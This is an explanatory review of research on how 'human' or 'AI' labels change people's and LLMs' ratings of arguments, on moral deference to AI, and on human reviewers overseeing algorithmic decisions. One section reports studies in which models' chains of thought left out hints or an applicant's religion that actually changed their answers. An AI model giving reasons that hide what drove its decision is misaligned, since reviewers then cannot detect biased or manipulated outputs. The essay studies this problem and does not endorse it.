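Labels did not significantly affect ratings of sound comments, but labeling flawed comments "human" or "human with AI assistance" raised their ratings by almost a point compared with no label.

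The AI label did not make readers noticeably stricter. They rated flawed comments 0.13 points higher with the AI label than with no label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published test statistic implies that the true difference is probably between 0.03 points lower and 0.30 points higher, so any extra strictness toward AI was probably tiny. An experiment with only the human and AI labels would have found a gap of 0.82 points, which people might have mistaken for harshness toward AI.

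This is human favoritism, which Zhang and Gosline had found in ratings of advertisements, but here only bad arguments benefited from the human label. Participants also trusted the commenter more under the human label (3.69 out of 5) than under the AI label (2.93) or no label (2.83). Similarly, participants in a study by Beckmann, Link and Bachl, *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful*, rated arguments for the flu vaccine more favourably under an expert label than under an AI label or no label, according to a summary in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026).

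The two mixed labels had very different effects, and participants' descriptions of how the comments were written suggest why. One participant described the work of a human with AI assistance as "human opinions that have been lightly polished", while another thought that the label for an AI with human assistance meant "AI wrote something and a human gave feedback". People seem to have given the bonus to comments whose ideas they thought came from a human.

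### More than a lower bar

The human label made readers more lenient toward flawed comments, but a lower bar for accepting comments only partly describes the change. Suppose a reader with no label accepts 80 of 100 sound comments and 40 of 100 flawed ones, which gives a discrimination (d′) of 1.09 and a criterion (c) of −0.29. If the human label only lowered the criterion until the reader accepted 65 flawed comments, the reader would also accept about 93 sound ones. If the reader instead accepts 65 flawed comments but still only 80 sound ones, d′ falls to 0.46 and c to −0.61, meaning the reader accepts more comments overall and is also worse at telling sound ones from flawed ones.

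The results look more like the second case, since ratings rose only for flawed comments. The comparison is approximate because participants rated comments instead of accepting or rejecting them, and average ratings are not enough to calculate d′. The researchers have published their data, so someone could estimate d′ by counting a rating of 4 or 5 as acceptance.

Nahar and colleagues think readers relied on the label and examined the reasoning less carefully. This would explain why the label affected only flawed comments, since a sound argument has no mistakes for a careless reader to miss. Participants under the two human-led labels also finished sooner, averaging 25 minutes and 5 seconds, compared with 28 minutes and 17 seconds for the others. The difference is six seconds per comment if all of that time was spent on the comments. However, people may also finish sooner because they see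 nothing wrong, so the times don't show that haste caused the errors.

Readers had little sense that they were missing flaws. Their confidence in their ratings of flawed comments did not differ significantly between the human label (3.79 out of 5) and the AI label (3.87). When asked to rank the five kinds of source by preference, 461 of the 505 participants put undisclosed authorship last, although the group with no label had been best at telling sound comments from flawed ones.

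### Doubts about the size of the effect

The effect is unusually large for a label. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, relationship advice scored 3.91 for satisfaction under a human label and 3.60 under an AI label, a gap of 0.31 points on a scale as long as the one used for the flawed comments. The published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.3 standard deviations of people's average ratings for the advice and 1.4 for the flawed comments. Averaging over 16 comments removes more noise than averaging over five pieces of advice, but that can hardly explain all of the difference.

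The difference between the effects of the human label and no label is also odd, since readers in earlier experiments mostly assumed that a person had written unlabeled text. Readers in 2026 may be more suspicious. Or the experiment itself may have made them suspicious, because it began with a short introduction to errors in reasoning. Participants who then read "All comments are written by a human" may have found this reassuring, while those who read nothing about the source stayed on guard. If so, the human label might have a smaller effect on people reading the news who aren't looking for mistakes.

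The answer key is also less certain than the table makes it look. Even expert annotators often disagree about the fallacies in this collection of comments. The snake comment shows why, since the fact that a fear has saved lives is some reason to keep it, whether or not it is traditional. This uncertainty can't explain the effect of the labels, because every group judged the same comments. But some readers who rated a "flawed" comment highly may have had good reason to.

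The absence of a penalty on AI may not apply to other kinds of text. PsyPost describes research on creative writing in which readers consistently gave lower ratings to text they thought a machine had written. In one experiment, with 3,590 participants, asking people to judge objective qualities such as coherence and logic did not reduce the penalty.

### The missing test with moral arguments

Nahar and colleagues avoided charged subjects. They chose articles on topics such as digital rights, culture and the environment, and removed any headline that two LLMs rated as more than slightly political or emotional. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with moral arguments.

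The method could be adapted, because moral arguments contain the same fallacies. One of the researchers' examples of a false dilemma is itself a moral judgment: "I thought you were a good person, but you weren't at church today." An experimenter could write sound and flawed arguments for the same moral conclusion and show them under human and AI labels. For example, a sound argument for keeping a promise might be that someone has made plans because of it, while a flawed one might be only that people have always kept promises.

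People may be less able to see a flaw in an argument whose conclusion they favour, whoever wrote it, which could reduce the label's influence. They may also think that a person has more standing than a machine to talk about right and wrong, which could make the human label more influential. The experimenter would need to record participants' own views first, as Myers and Everett did, and analyse each kind of moral argument separately.

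### LLMs as judges

Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments to three LLMs, with the same labels and rating scales. These are some of the average ratings:

| Model | Comments | No label | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Sound | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Flawed | 2.72 | 2.83 | 2.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sound | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Flawed | 2.33 | 2.41 | 2.29 |
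| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sound | 2.94 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flawed | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.18 |

No model's results differed significantly between any two labels after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They conclude that the models were largely stable and that label bias in judging fallacies is mainly a human weakness.

The models may still have had a slight bias against comments labelled as AI, mainly sound ones, whereas people gave higher ratings to flawed arguments labelled as human. The AI label has the lowest rating in every row of the table, and the overall effect of the labels was statistically significant, though small. Compared with no label, the AI label lowered ratings of sound comments by 0.21 to 0.29 points and ratings of flawed comments by 0.02 to 0.14. When the researchers tried other instructions, the only significant difference between labels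 was in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated sound comments 2.94 with the AI label and 3.21 with no label.

The models were also no better than people at separating sound from flawed comments when the comments had no label. The difference between the ratings of sound and flawed comments was 1.47 points for people, 1.34 for Gemini, 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.74 for Claude. The models had an advantage when comments were labeled as human, where the difference fell to 0.42 for people but was still 1.26 for Gemini. Nahar and colleagues suggest using people and LLMs together, partly because they miss different flaws. People were relatively generous to hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, while the models were relatively generous to appeals to nature and tradition.

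Other research shows that a stated source can greatly change an LLM's judgment. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100% under ten descriptions of the source, producing 192,000 ratings. With no source given, average agreement was above 90%.

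Naming an LLM as the author changed each model's average agreement by less than one percentage point compared with giving no source, which is consistent with the small effects on the fallacy ratings. Nationality mattered much more. When the supposed author was "a person from China", the average agreement of DeepSeek's model fell by about 6 points across all topics and by about 24 on international relations. In one case, it agreed 85% with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty from "a person" and 0% when the statement came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that someone from China should be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 agreed 95% with an argument for universal public healthcare from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA".

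Germani and Spitale suggest that the models were judging whether the statement fitted the views they expected from its author, which amounts to holding different authors to different standards. An LLM could make the same mistake with moral reasoning if it expected an AI to argue from consequences and marked it down for arguing from duty, but the experiment did not test this.

The label's effect also seems to depend on the type of question. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that both people and LLMs trusted information more when it was labeled as human-written. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), three LLMs answered questions using documents and cited the ones they had relied on. Stating who had written the documents changed the quality of these citations by 3% to 18%, and the models could be biased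 toward documents with a named human source. An author's identity is more relevant to trust than to whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so models that largely ignore the label when judging fallacies may still use it when choosing what to believe.

### Labels that readers do not notice

A label can fail to change ratings because readers don't care who wrote the text or because they never noticed the label. König and colleagues had this problem in an experiment on nutrition advice in Germany. Their 774 participants each read a short ChatGPT text about diets, supplements or snacks. About half saw a note below the text saying that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. The others saw no source.

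Readers with the note rated the text's trustworthiness 5.21 out of 7, and readers without it 5.38. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061), and there was even less evidence that the note affected how interesting or understandable people found the text, or whether they meant to act on it or share it. But when the researchers later asked whether the text had said who wrote it, only 159 of the 383 people shown the note (41.5%) said yes, and 135 of those (35% of everyone shown the note) correctly named ChatGPT or an AI.

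If 35% of readers notice the note and trust the argument half a point less, while the rest are unaffected, the group's average falls by 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.17 points, which is the difference König and colleagues observed. That difference could also be due to chance, with the note affecting no one. Dividing the published margin of error by 0.35 gives a range from no effect to a drop of about 0.8 standard deviations among those who noticed, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people respond to a label they have read.

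An experiment is also much less likely to detect a label's effect when many readers don't notice the label. König and colleagues recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the label affects only 35% of readers, and shifts their judgments by 0.2, the average difference across all readers is 0.07. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the researchers would have needed about eight times as many people, or more than 6,000, to keep the same 80% chance.

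Comparing only the people who noticed the label with everyone who saw no label is also a problem, because participants who correctly named the AI had more education and knew more about nutrition. These differences could affect their ratings whatever the label said. For example, people who recalled a source were less willing to share the text than people who had overlooked the label (3.34 against 3.83 out of 7). The label may have put them off, or people who know more about nutrition may be more reluctant to pass on basic advice. Some participants may also have noticed the label but forgotten it, because they had to summarise the text in a message to a friend before they were asked about its source. Only 17 of the 569 people who wrote a message mentioned AI.

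A better solution is to make the label hard to miss and then analyse everyone. Festor and colleagues made the label hard to miss in their second experiment, and its effect on satisfaction became significant, but they still excluded people who failed the recall check. In the fallacy experiment, 86% of participants under the AI label and 87% under the human label identified their label correctly afterwards. The results were almost the same among the 415 participants across all groups who answered this question correctly, so inattention does not explain why the AI label did not make readers stricter.

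*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also reports a null result. The experiment gave more than 1,500 Americans messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and told some of them that an AI or a human expert had written the message. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 points, and the label made no difference. Most participants believed the labels, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, so inattention is unlikely to explain the result.

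## When the source is a good reason to judge an argument differently

In the fallacy experiment, readers rated identical flawed comments almost a point higher when they thought a person had written them, which looks like a mistake. Whether it is a mistake to treat identical reasoning differently depends on what people are judging and how much of it they can check.

The case against judging an argument by its source starts from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and this depends only on what the sentences mean. Suppose someone argues that Helen should redirect the gas because this will kill one person instead of six, and because fewer deaths are better when nobody can prevent them all. Signing the argument with a philosopher's name or a chatbot's changes neither the premises nor the step to the conclusion. Logicians call it the genetic fallacy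 to dismiss a claim because of its origin rather than a fault in it, and accepting a claim because of its origin is the same mistake.

### Claims that readers cannot check

Many arguments also contain testimony, claims that readers have to accept on the author's word. If Helen hears over the phone that the other room holds only one soldier, the strength of the whole argument depends on whether the caller knows how many soldiers are there. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) accept that an argument should sometimes be judged without regard to its source, but they point out that people should treat medical advice from a doctor differently from medical advice on an anonymous blog.

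A study of 97 students aged about 16 to 18 in South Wales tested whether people consider both the source of an argument and the evidence it gives. In one of four short dialogues, Dave says a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty experiments found no side effects. He read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email from "excitingnews@wowee.com". Students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Going by the published statistics, the better source raised the rating by about 2.9 points and the extra experiments raised it by about 1.8. The extra experiments made more difference when the report came from *Science* (about 2.3 points) than when it came from the email (about 1.3). This is sensible, since a report of fifty experiments adds little support if the sender made them up.

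A reader often doesn't need to rely on testimony. Landes and colleagues give the example of a friend who tells you not to buy an expensive mountain bike. The friend may know little about your taste in bikes but can remind you that you only want one for a flat, paved ride to work. You can check that reason yourself, so it would be just as good from someone you distrust.

Most of the dilemmas in this research are more like the bike case than the drug case. Participants learn from the story, not the advisor, that six patients will die and that the other room holds one soldier. So someone who rates an AI's argument about Helen lower than a person's cannot justify the lower rating by doubting the AI's facts.

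### Arguments that merely look sound

An author's reliability can still matter when readers have all the facts, because they may miss a flaw in the reasoning. Hahn and colleagues, building on earlier work by Hahn and Oaksford, treat the source as part of the evidence. They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

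We can treat the fact that an argument looks sound as evidence of this kind. Take an invented reader who thinks a conclusion is as likely to be right as wrong, a prior belief of 0.5. A plain writer's arguments look sound to this reader with probability 0.9 when the conclusion is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. A fluent writer can make almost anything look sound, so the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8. After reading an argument that looks sound, the reader should believe the conclusion with these probabilities:

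Plain writer: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Fluent writer: (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.475 / 0.875 = 0.54

A reader might rate both arguments as equally logical and still be right to believe the plain writer's conclusion more than the fluent writer's. The fluent writer could well be an LLM, but could also be a barrister or a speechwriter. A reader who discounts the LLM's argument but not the barrister's is responding to the label rather than to fluency.

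The discount should also shrink as the reader checks more carefully. Suppose the reader reads the fluent writer's argument line by line, so that arguments for wrong conclusions look sound with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8. The reader's belief in the conclusion then rises to 0.475 / 0.625, or 0.76, about the same as for the plain writer. Weighing the source is a substitute for checking, so it is more reasonable for someone skimming a chatbot's reply than for a reviewer who has time to check the argument.

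An unreliable source also limits how far any message can change a belief. Hahn and colleagues use a source with a 60% chance of being reliable. Suppose it always tells the truth if reliable and otherwise answers yes or no at random. Its "yes" is correct with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so a reader who initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5 should not go above 0.8, however impressive the report sounds.

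These numbers are hard to estimate for moral arguments, because there are no agreed answers to count mistakes against. A partial check is to ask the same author to argue the opposite. If both arguments look equally good, either one alone should change the reader's mind very little. ChatGPT would have done badly on this check in 2022, when it argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five.

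### Accepting a moral claim on trust

Helen's dilemma also includes a claim that nobody can look up, that fewer deaths justify killing someone. Philosophers use the term "moral deference" for accepting such a claim on someone else's word. Hills (2013) explains in *Moral Testimony* why this seems odd. If you are wondering whether to eat meat, you can reasonably take a friend's word that animals suffer. But it seems odd to accept that eating them is wrong only because the friend says so, even if the friend is right and you would gain knowledge by it.

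Hills explains the difference by saying that deference doesn't give you an understanding of why the claim is true. Understanding why means being able to follow someone's explanation, put it in your own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and give the reason for the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones. Someone who hears only "keep your promise and sell your uncle the laptop" knows what to do this time, but someone who understands why could also work out that the promise matters less if the uncle has since bought another laptop.

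Understanding also lets people do the right thing for the right reason. In Hills's version of an example from Kant, a shopkeeper gives customers the correct change only because someone said it was right. The action is right but lacks moral worth, because the shopkeeper is not responding to what makes it right. Robert Howell objects to deference on grounds of character. A person who accepts on trust that they should help the needy may feel no urge to do so, and the belief may be unconnected to their other moral views.

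Other philosophers defend relying on moral testimony. Karen Jones describes Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. She argues that he should accept women's word that certain men are sexist even when he can't see why. Julia Markovits argues that a patient who takes a medicine because the doctor recommends it is acting for a good reason, and that the same can be true of someone who follows moral advice. Paulina Sliwa thinks relying on moral testimony seems odd because of the examples philosophers choose, which involve people ignorant of basic morality, people dodging responsibility, or questions so disputed that nobody could identify a reliable advisor.

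The two sides partly agree. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, grants that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on testimony. Hills concludes that deference is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable, and that people who would judge badly on their own may do better to follow someone else. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding if it is cooperative rather than deferential.

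These objections apply to a wise priest as much as to a chatbot. They are a reason to examine an AI's arguments yourself, as you should a person's, but not a reason to rate them lower. Landes and colleagues argue that deferring to an LLM is worse than deferring to a person, because an LLM produces likely sequences of words with no concern for truth. But a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and we rely on it because it is accurate. The better objection is that we don't know how accurate LLMs are on moral questions.

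*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that when an AI is more accurate than you, its answer should count as one strong reason among others, because it may have missed something you know. The opposing view is that the AI's answer should replace your own reasons, because mixing in your weaker judgment would only lower accuracy. Lange says users should reconsider deferring when the question is outside the system's proven area, when the system shows bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence it probably overlooked. Lange's examples are mostly from medicine. On contested moral questions, no LLM has a proven record and thoughtful people disagree, so at least two of these conditions nearly always apply to LLMs, as they do to most human ethicists.

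### Written reasons that did not produce the answer

A reviewer of AI decisions often sees a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer, and may take it as a record of how the model got there. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this assumption with 12 models whose weights are public. The models answered 498 academic multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint toward a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and Young used another LLM to judge whether the first model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

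The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% when the hint claimed that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. A cruder keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the final answer would usually miss it.

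The exact rates depend on the method. A second way of scoring the same cases gave 82.6% rather than 69.7%. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, while an earlier study with less explicit hints found 39%. Even at the highest of these rates, the stated reasons for many answers omit something that changed the answer.

The hints were artificial, but a similar problem occurs with ordinary decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one respect. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, saying the debt was too high for the income, and approved the other, saying good credit outweighed the same debt. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations might find nothing wrong with it. Across 2,500 applications,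 the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the two decisions in a pair differed, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

The user's own moral outlook can also be a hidden influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as whether the user was utilitarian. When an answer matched the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to mention tailoring it if the information came from a retrieved document than if it was in the user's message. Another LLM then scored how tailored the answers seemed. It scored an answer that followed the preference higher than one that didn't about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the chain of thought improved this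 by at most 2 percentage points.

Chains of thought are sometimes more informative than this. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to be faithful when a model needs them to get the answer, and other evidence that a model may keep writing long after its answer is fixed. A model probably needs intermediate steps to add up a patient's drug doses, but it may not need them to conclude that someone should keep a promise. Its moral reasoning could therefore be a less reliable record of how it reached its answer than its arithmetic is, though these studies did not compare the two.

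Kasat and colleagues checked whether models' reasons matched their choices in moral dilemmas. They classed 86% of the models' answers in Kohlberg's two highest stages, which typically account for about 20% of human answers. The reasons broadly matched the choices, but some models appealed to abstract principles while choosing actions that the researchers associated with a lower stage. This is weak evidence that the reasons were insincere, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same action with reasons from several stages.

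People don't reliably report what influenced their judgments either. In the footbridge experiment, participants underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice had influenced them. But a reviewer has far more practice guessing what might lie behind a colleague's stated reasons than guessing which sentence in a loan file changed a model's output.

### Judging this argument and relying on the next one

An unfaithful explanation can still be a good argument. If the applicant's debt really is too high, that is a reason to refuse the loan, whatever led the model to write it. But the reviewer can't infer that the model will refuse the next applicant with the same debt. Agreeing with the explanation is therefore separate from relying on the model, which requires evidence from more than one case.

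van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, provide some. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four models judge several versions of each. Small changes, such as a different location or an extra irrelevant sentence, reversed or altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This was within the range of 4% to 13% by which models disagreed with themselves when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

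Two people checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that the central conflict was intact in all of them. But the retellings also removed the forum's vocabulary, which may have affected the verdicts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. The study didn't test human judges, who might also be swayed by the storyteller.

Participants in the trust experiments seemed to treat good advice as more of a fluke when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. These results make that suspicion more reasonable, at least for the models tested. A user can test this by telling the model the same story from the other person's side. If the verdict changes, the user has learned something about the model, but the first argument is still as strong as it was before.

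### Which differences are defensible

Readers can reasonably believe a conclusion less when its author could have argued just as convincingly for the opposite, or when it depends on facts the author may have got wrong. They can also reasonably rely less on a model whose verdicts change when the same case is described differently. They should treat a person with any of these weaknesses the same way.

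Holding an AI and a person to different standards is harder to defend. Someone who accepts a chatbot's argument for a sacrifice but rejects the same argument from a person is judging the argument inconsistently. It may still be reasonable to think less of the person for making it, since they could be a less safe friend. Wanting a doctor rather than a machine to decide about an operation is a separate matter, because it concerns who has the authority to decide, not the reasoning.

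The bonus that readers gave to flawed comments by humans can't be justified in this way. The researchers asked how logical the reasoning was, and readers could judge that from the comment itself. The best defence, that readers were being charitable, would explain the bonus but not justify it. Whoever wrote the comment about snakes may know more about them than it includes, and readers may have filled in what was missing. That would also explain why sound comments, which had no gaps to fill, got no bonus. But the label gave no information about what the writer knew, and a reader who supplies the missing premise is rating a better argument than the one the comment contains.

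## Officials and other reviewers who check algorithmic recommendations

Reviewers are responsible for checking an AI's decisions and overruling them when necessary. If they miss a mistake, it can harm a patient, a defendant or a child, whereas a survey participant who accepts a bad argument from an AI usually harms nobody. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, where the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where the reviewer fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

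Reviewers might also accept only the recommendations that match a conclusion they already prefer. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) contrast this confirmation bias with automation bias, which is following the computer whatever it recommends. They explain why either could affect officials who deal directly with the public.

### One prediction from an algorithm or an expert

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people trust algorithms too much. They gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants who believed that an algorithm had made the prediction did not follow it more often than those who believed that a human expert had.

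A second experiment also found no automation bias. This one varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, or following advice when it fits a stereotype. Selective adherence did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the expert. A third experiment, with civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

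The study found no automation bias here only in the sense that people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. Both groups could still have followed a doubtful prediction too readily. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Gaube and colleagues found something similar among doctors. People had written all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made the doctors significantly less accurate, whichever label it had.

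Selective adherence is easy to miss in an organisation's records. Suppose a reviewer overrules 10 of 100 predictions about minority teachers and 30 of 100 equally doubtful predictions about other teachers. The overall override rate of 20% might suggest that the reviewer is exercising independent judgement. An auditor would find the problem only by comparing the two groups.

### Child-protection staff who saw faulty scores

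A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what experienced staff do when a tool goes wrong. Since August 2016, staff at the county's child-welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether a call needs an investigation. The tool calculates the score from family records, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If it rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labels the investigation mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

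For more than a year, the tool received some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values. Most scores were still correct or close, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with staff's decisions.

Staff paid some attention to the tool. They investigated 58% of calls that deserved the mandatory label before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. But they often noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported their judgment, since the county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low and in 15% of the others. Calls that deserved the mandatory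 label were about as likely to be investigated even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were less good at rejecting false alarms. They declined to investigate 43% of the calls that wrongly carried the mandatory label, compared with 34% of all calls that carried it. This suggests they could tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent, but they still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled calls. Doing so was not always a mistake, because a call can be alarming enough to investigate whatever the family's score.

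This is good evidence that reviewers can catch errors and don't just disagree more. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues defined an error as a difference from the score the tool would have given with correct inputs. Staff could see the correct records, so they had a direct way to notice these errors. The study does not show whether they would catch the tool's mistakes when its inputs were right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the calls, could look up the records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New employees who have always had a score might do worse. The same conditions would matter for someone reviewing an LLM's decisions. For example, a reviewer who sees only the model's summary of a case cannot notice what it left out.

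### Overrides that make decisions worse

Ben Green and Yiling Chen found less encouraging results in experiments with risk scores like those American judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) summarises these experiments together with related work. Algorithmic advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were bad at judging when the algorithm was wrong, and they usually made the prediction worse when they departed from its advice. They also showed racial bias in how they used the advice.

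Green and Chen also found that participants in simulated pretrial decisions gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, when they saw a risk score, apparently without realising it. How much a defendant's liberty should count against the risk of a crime is a moral question that the score does not settle. A reviewer could therefore check the score carefully, even reject it, and still judge the case differently after seeing it.

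Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often override these tools to detain defendants the tools would release, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A judge might detain someone against the tool's advice because of something learned in court, but the racial difference is much harder to defend. Police officers in a London trial of live facial recognition, by contrast, trusted the system too much. They judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as the matches actually were.

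Judges can also follow recommendations that contain human errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study from Maryland, where staff had made mistakes in sentencing recommendations without any machine involved. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

The hotline staff had other information about each case, which is probably why they did better than Green and Chen's participants. Someone who sees only a short profile and a score has little evidence for judging whether the score is wrong.

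### Doctors with wrong AI advice

Detection rates are clearer in medicine, because experts can often establish the right diagnosis. One measure, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes from an earlier review, counts the cases in which a wrong machine output changed a person's correct first judgment. It excludes cases that the person would have got wrong anyway.

The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated these shares of the mammograms correctly:

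| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Some of each gap may reflect help from right suggestions, because the comparison is not with radiologists who had no suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another simulated experiment, wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

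Pathologists who used a working model adopted far fewer of its errors than participants in the mammogram experiment did. In a randomised trial of a lung pathology system, each pathologist made diagnoses both with and without the AI. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of those 120 (10%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

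The two experiments differed in many ways, so the error rate may not explain the contrast. The lung model was wrong 2.3% of the time, while the mammogram suggestions, excluding the first ten, were wrong 30% of the time. When errors are as rare as the lung model's, an organisation can learn little from overall accuracy about whether its reviewers catch them. Reviewers who approved everything would still be right in almost 98% of cases.

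Neither of these systems was an LLM, but *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested doctors with LLM output on rare blood diseases. The doctors answered once, then again after seeing the model's response, and a third time after seeing its chain of thought and analysis. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the chain of thought did not reduce this effect. The result is hard to interpret because an unchanged answer may be a correct one that the doctor rightly kept despite bad advice. The estimate was also very imprecise (odds ratio 46, confidence interval 6 to 5,868). Still, the doctors tended to give biased responses neutral or negative ratings, so they seem to have noticed a problem but been unable to correct it.

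*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials that give indirect evidence on how well doctors work with LLMs. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, it raised their scores on patient-care tasks but made them slower. In the third, AI assistance improved diagnosis. In the second and third trials, doctors working with the model did not reliably outperform the model alone, as they should have if they had accepted its right answers and corrected its wrong ones.

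Doctors do not always copy what an LLM gives them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers could not tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is little evidence of whether doctors noticed the chatbot's errors, since doctors who ignored the chatbot would have written similar notes.

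### Responsibility for bail advice

Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that accountability reduces automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the size of the bias seems to depend on accountability, the task and the interface. The public's views about responsibility could therefore affect how reviewers behave.

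Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, had about 200 Americans judge bail advice. Each participant read the cases of eight real defendants from Florida. An AI program advised the judge in four of the cases, and another judge did so in the other four. The judge always followed the advice. Participants also learned whether each defendant had committed a new crime within two years, and then rated statements about the advisor's responsibility.

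Participants blamed the AI and human advisors to a similar degree and considered them similarly liable for compensation. But they were more likely to say that protecting the defendant's rights or preventing a crime was the advisor's task, and that the advisor had the authority and skill to do it, when the advisor was human. A second experiment, in which the AI or human made the decision directly, had much the same results.

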